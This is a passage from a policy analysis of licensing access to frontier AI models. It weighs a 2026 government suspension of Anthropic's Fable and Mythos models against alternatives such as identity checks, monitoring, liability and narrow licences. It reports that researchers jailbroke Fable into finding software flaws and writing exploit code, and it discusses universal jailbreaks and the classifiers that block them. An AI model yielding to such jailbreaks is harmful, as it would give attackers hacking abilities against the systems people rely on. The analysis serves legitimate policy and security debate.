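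The remedies the experts favoured also did not include operator licences. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus, they put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if frontier models had closed weights and strong protection against jailbreaks, and if companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. A terrorist who has switched to an open model still has to get the DNA, so screening can work even where *r* is close to 1.

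### The June suspension, for and against

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the clearest example of how access restrictions harm defenders. The government had a report describing how Amazon researchers got round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that this convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous hacking abilities were imminent.

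The officials' worry was reasonable in principle. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Any Fable subscriber who learned it would then have something close to Mythos.

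But the Amazon report was weak evidence that this was about to happen. When Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, all eight succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the security expert Alex Stamos reached the same conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

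In an open letter led by Stamos, more than 100 security experts, including people at Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were only months behind (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). They also called it dangerous to take the best defensive tools away from Americans without a good reason.

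These arguments conflict. Defenders lose a lot by switching to other models only if the suspended models are much better, and in that case criminals would want them too. The experts could reply that Fable's safeguards stopped most criminal uses anyway, so the suspension mainly affected honest users, which is a good argument for Fable but not for Mythos.

Some evidence suggests that the stronger models matter to defenders. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Firefox team found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview and fixed them all in a single release. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs. The two projects may have differed in effort and in what they counted, but differences in counting alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

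The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a drawback that has outlasted the suspension.

The suspension disrupted more legitimate work than a well-run licence would, because a licence would not normally shut out everyone. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationality, as a licence might require, American defenders could have kept working.

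Licensing is more likely to delay access than to deny it outright. Two days before the suspension, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology leaders in federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. If government departments struggle with this process, a rural hospital can expect more difficulty.

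### When the losses exceed the gains

Defenders shut out by a licence can also look for substitutes, but they have less freedom to use them. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." For example, a bank's rules may forbid it from using a Chinese model that a thief can download in an afternoon.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that misuse causes 100 units of harm and that defenders using the licensed models would prevent a separate 100 units. Suppose also that licensing blocks or delays a tenth of the defenders' work, and that the defenders affected are half as likely as criminals to find a substitute.

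| Substitute | Misuse prevented | Protection lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 27 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| Good | 13.2 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Near parity | 1.5 | 5.25 | −3.75 |

As substitutes improve, the gain from the licence falls by 94 per cent but the loss falls by only 45 per cent. The licence reaches the break-even point sooner if the licensing body is slow. If the body delayed a fifth of the defensive work instead of a tenth, the licence would do slightly more harm than good even in the middle row.

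### Costs to other lawful users

The table leaves out people who neither attack nor defend computer systems, some of whom would lose privacy. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that the policy causes real difficulties with its customers. A licence would add identity documents and a statement of purpose to the data held. A woman asking how to leave a violent husband, or a journalist studying a government's surveillance software, has good reason not to want her name linked to her questions, and a theft of the licensing records would expose both.

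People abroad may lose access altogether. Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Stokel-Walker that the United States damages its own security if its allies can't protect their power grids and banks with the best tools. He compared the suspension to the American export controls of the 1990s, which treated encryption as a munition. Software companies sold strong encryption at home and weaker versions overseas. In 2015, after those rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys and that attackers could exploit this.

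Some foreign customers will leave even if they qualify for a licence. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck said that security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the market overnight. One alternative is "sovereign AI", meaning systems their own country controls.

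A licence also raises costs for small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules on the uses of AI are often more burdensome than rules on the models, because every user has to comply and some will give up on the technology. They would instead regulate the five to ten American companies that build frontier systems. Suppose 100,000 small firms each spent $2,000 on a licence application, a total of $200 million. For the same amount, ten developers could each spend $20 million on better safeguards. The large companies could also afford this more easily, whereas a $2,000 application might deter a three-person firm from using AI.

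### Six ways to reduce misuse

A general licence also has to do better than cheaper measures, several of which AI companies already use.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| General operator licence | Raises *d* for the largest possible *s* | Everyone has to apply, and many honest people fail |
| Licence for a narrow high-risk tier | Raises *d* for a small *s*, where *r* and *f* are lowest | Delays for specialists |
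| Identity check alone | Raises *d* somewhat, by making offenders easier to trace and fake accounts dearer | Loss of anonymity, and trouble for people without documents |
| Monitoring and account bans | Raises *d* after access begins, by stopping offenders partway | Loss of privacy, and wrongful bans |
| Liability for operators | Makes operators more careful, and raises *d* for those with money to lose | Lawsuits and insurance |
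| Voluntary certification | Makes some operators more careful; barely changes *d* | Fees for those who take part |

The narrow tier compares well with the general licence. Suppose a tenth of misuse harm depends on advanced hacking or biology, for which substitutes are still weak. With *d* at 0.5, a licence for that work alone would prevent 4.5 per cent of all misuse, about a third of what the general licence prevents in the middle row. It could wrongly refuse about 99 per cent fewer people than the general licence would, because so few would need to apply. Some security experts who disliked the suspension like this approach. Mike Britton of Abnormal AI told ITPro that releasing Mythos to a vetted set of American organisations was the right model.

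A narrow licence can even help defenders. Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it harder for a jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. Without some way to vet people, a penetration tester would face these refusals indefinitely.

Suppose an identity check alone would stop or deter the people behind 30 per cent of the harm, and the full licence would stop or deter those behind 50 per cent. The licence's extra requirements then account for only 20 of those 50 percentage points. With a good substitute available, the full licence would prevent 13.2 per cent of misuse, and the extra requirements would account for 5.3 points of that.

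Monitoring can catch people whose applications would have looked respectable, such as the consultant in Mali who built a surveillance system. It also doesn't require predicting what an applicant will do later. But the harm may occur before monitoring detects the misuse, and banned users can return under new names. Monitoring and identity checks therefore work better together than either does alone.

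**Liability** would let victims sue an operator whose carelessness made an attack possible. A hospital's contractor might stop leaving its access keys online. Liability would do little to deter ransomware gangs, which already risk prison and are hard to sue. Setting the right level is difficult because a small firm whose carelessness leads to a $50 million break-in will go bankrupt long before it has paid in full. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might inspect their customers' security more often than a licensing board would.

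Voluntary certification would miss people who mean harm, because they wouldn't apply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a stronger version for developers. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify companies that opted in, and certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This protection would give developers a reason to join, but it would also remove some of the pressure on them to vet their customers, so the effect on misuse would depend heavily on how strict the private bodies were. Ball also points out that AI companies risk breaking competition law when they share safety information directly, and that an intermediary could share it for them. If the intermediary also passed on the names of banned users, it could provide one of the main benefits of a general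 licence without requiring anyone to apply.

### The best case for a general licence

The argument for licensing everybody is strongest if someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for a model like Fable. Licensing only the users of a narrow tier would protect the public only while the safeguards on the ordinary version held. If they failed, millions of anonymous subscribers could have the restricted abilities. With a general licence, everyone who could use the jailbreak would at least have passed a check, and investigators would have a name for each account.

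A broader licence would also reach misuse that a narrow tier misses, such as romance fraud and hacking disguised as ordinary programming. Banned users would find it harder to start again with another company, and rival developers would find it harder to copy Claude. If slower copying kept substitutes in the top row for longer, the licence would also stay effective for longer. When the possible harm includes an epidemic, even a 1.5 per cent reduction may justify considerable inconvenience.

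A general identity check with a shared ban list would also provide most of these benefits, since they come from knowing who customers are and sharing bans. The full licence adds a judgement about each applicant's purpose, which would be the hardest part to do well for so many people. Anthropic says Fable is deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At ten minutes each, 200 million applications would take almost 17,000 full-time reviewers a year, and ten minutes is not long enough to check a client reference. AI could review applications faster, but criminals could then use AI to practise theirs.

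The risk of catastrophe is also a reason to target the licence. Someone trying to start an epidemic needs help with biology, so a licence for advanced biological work would apply to the most dangerous requests without vetting people who want help with a cover letter. But classifiers would still have to recognise those requests, and a universal jailbreak would defeat the classifiers. The best response is probably to verify everyone's identity before they use a model as capable as Fable, and to require the full background check only for those who want its safeguards loosened.
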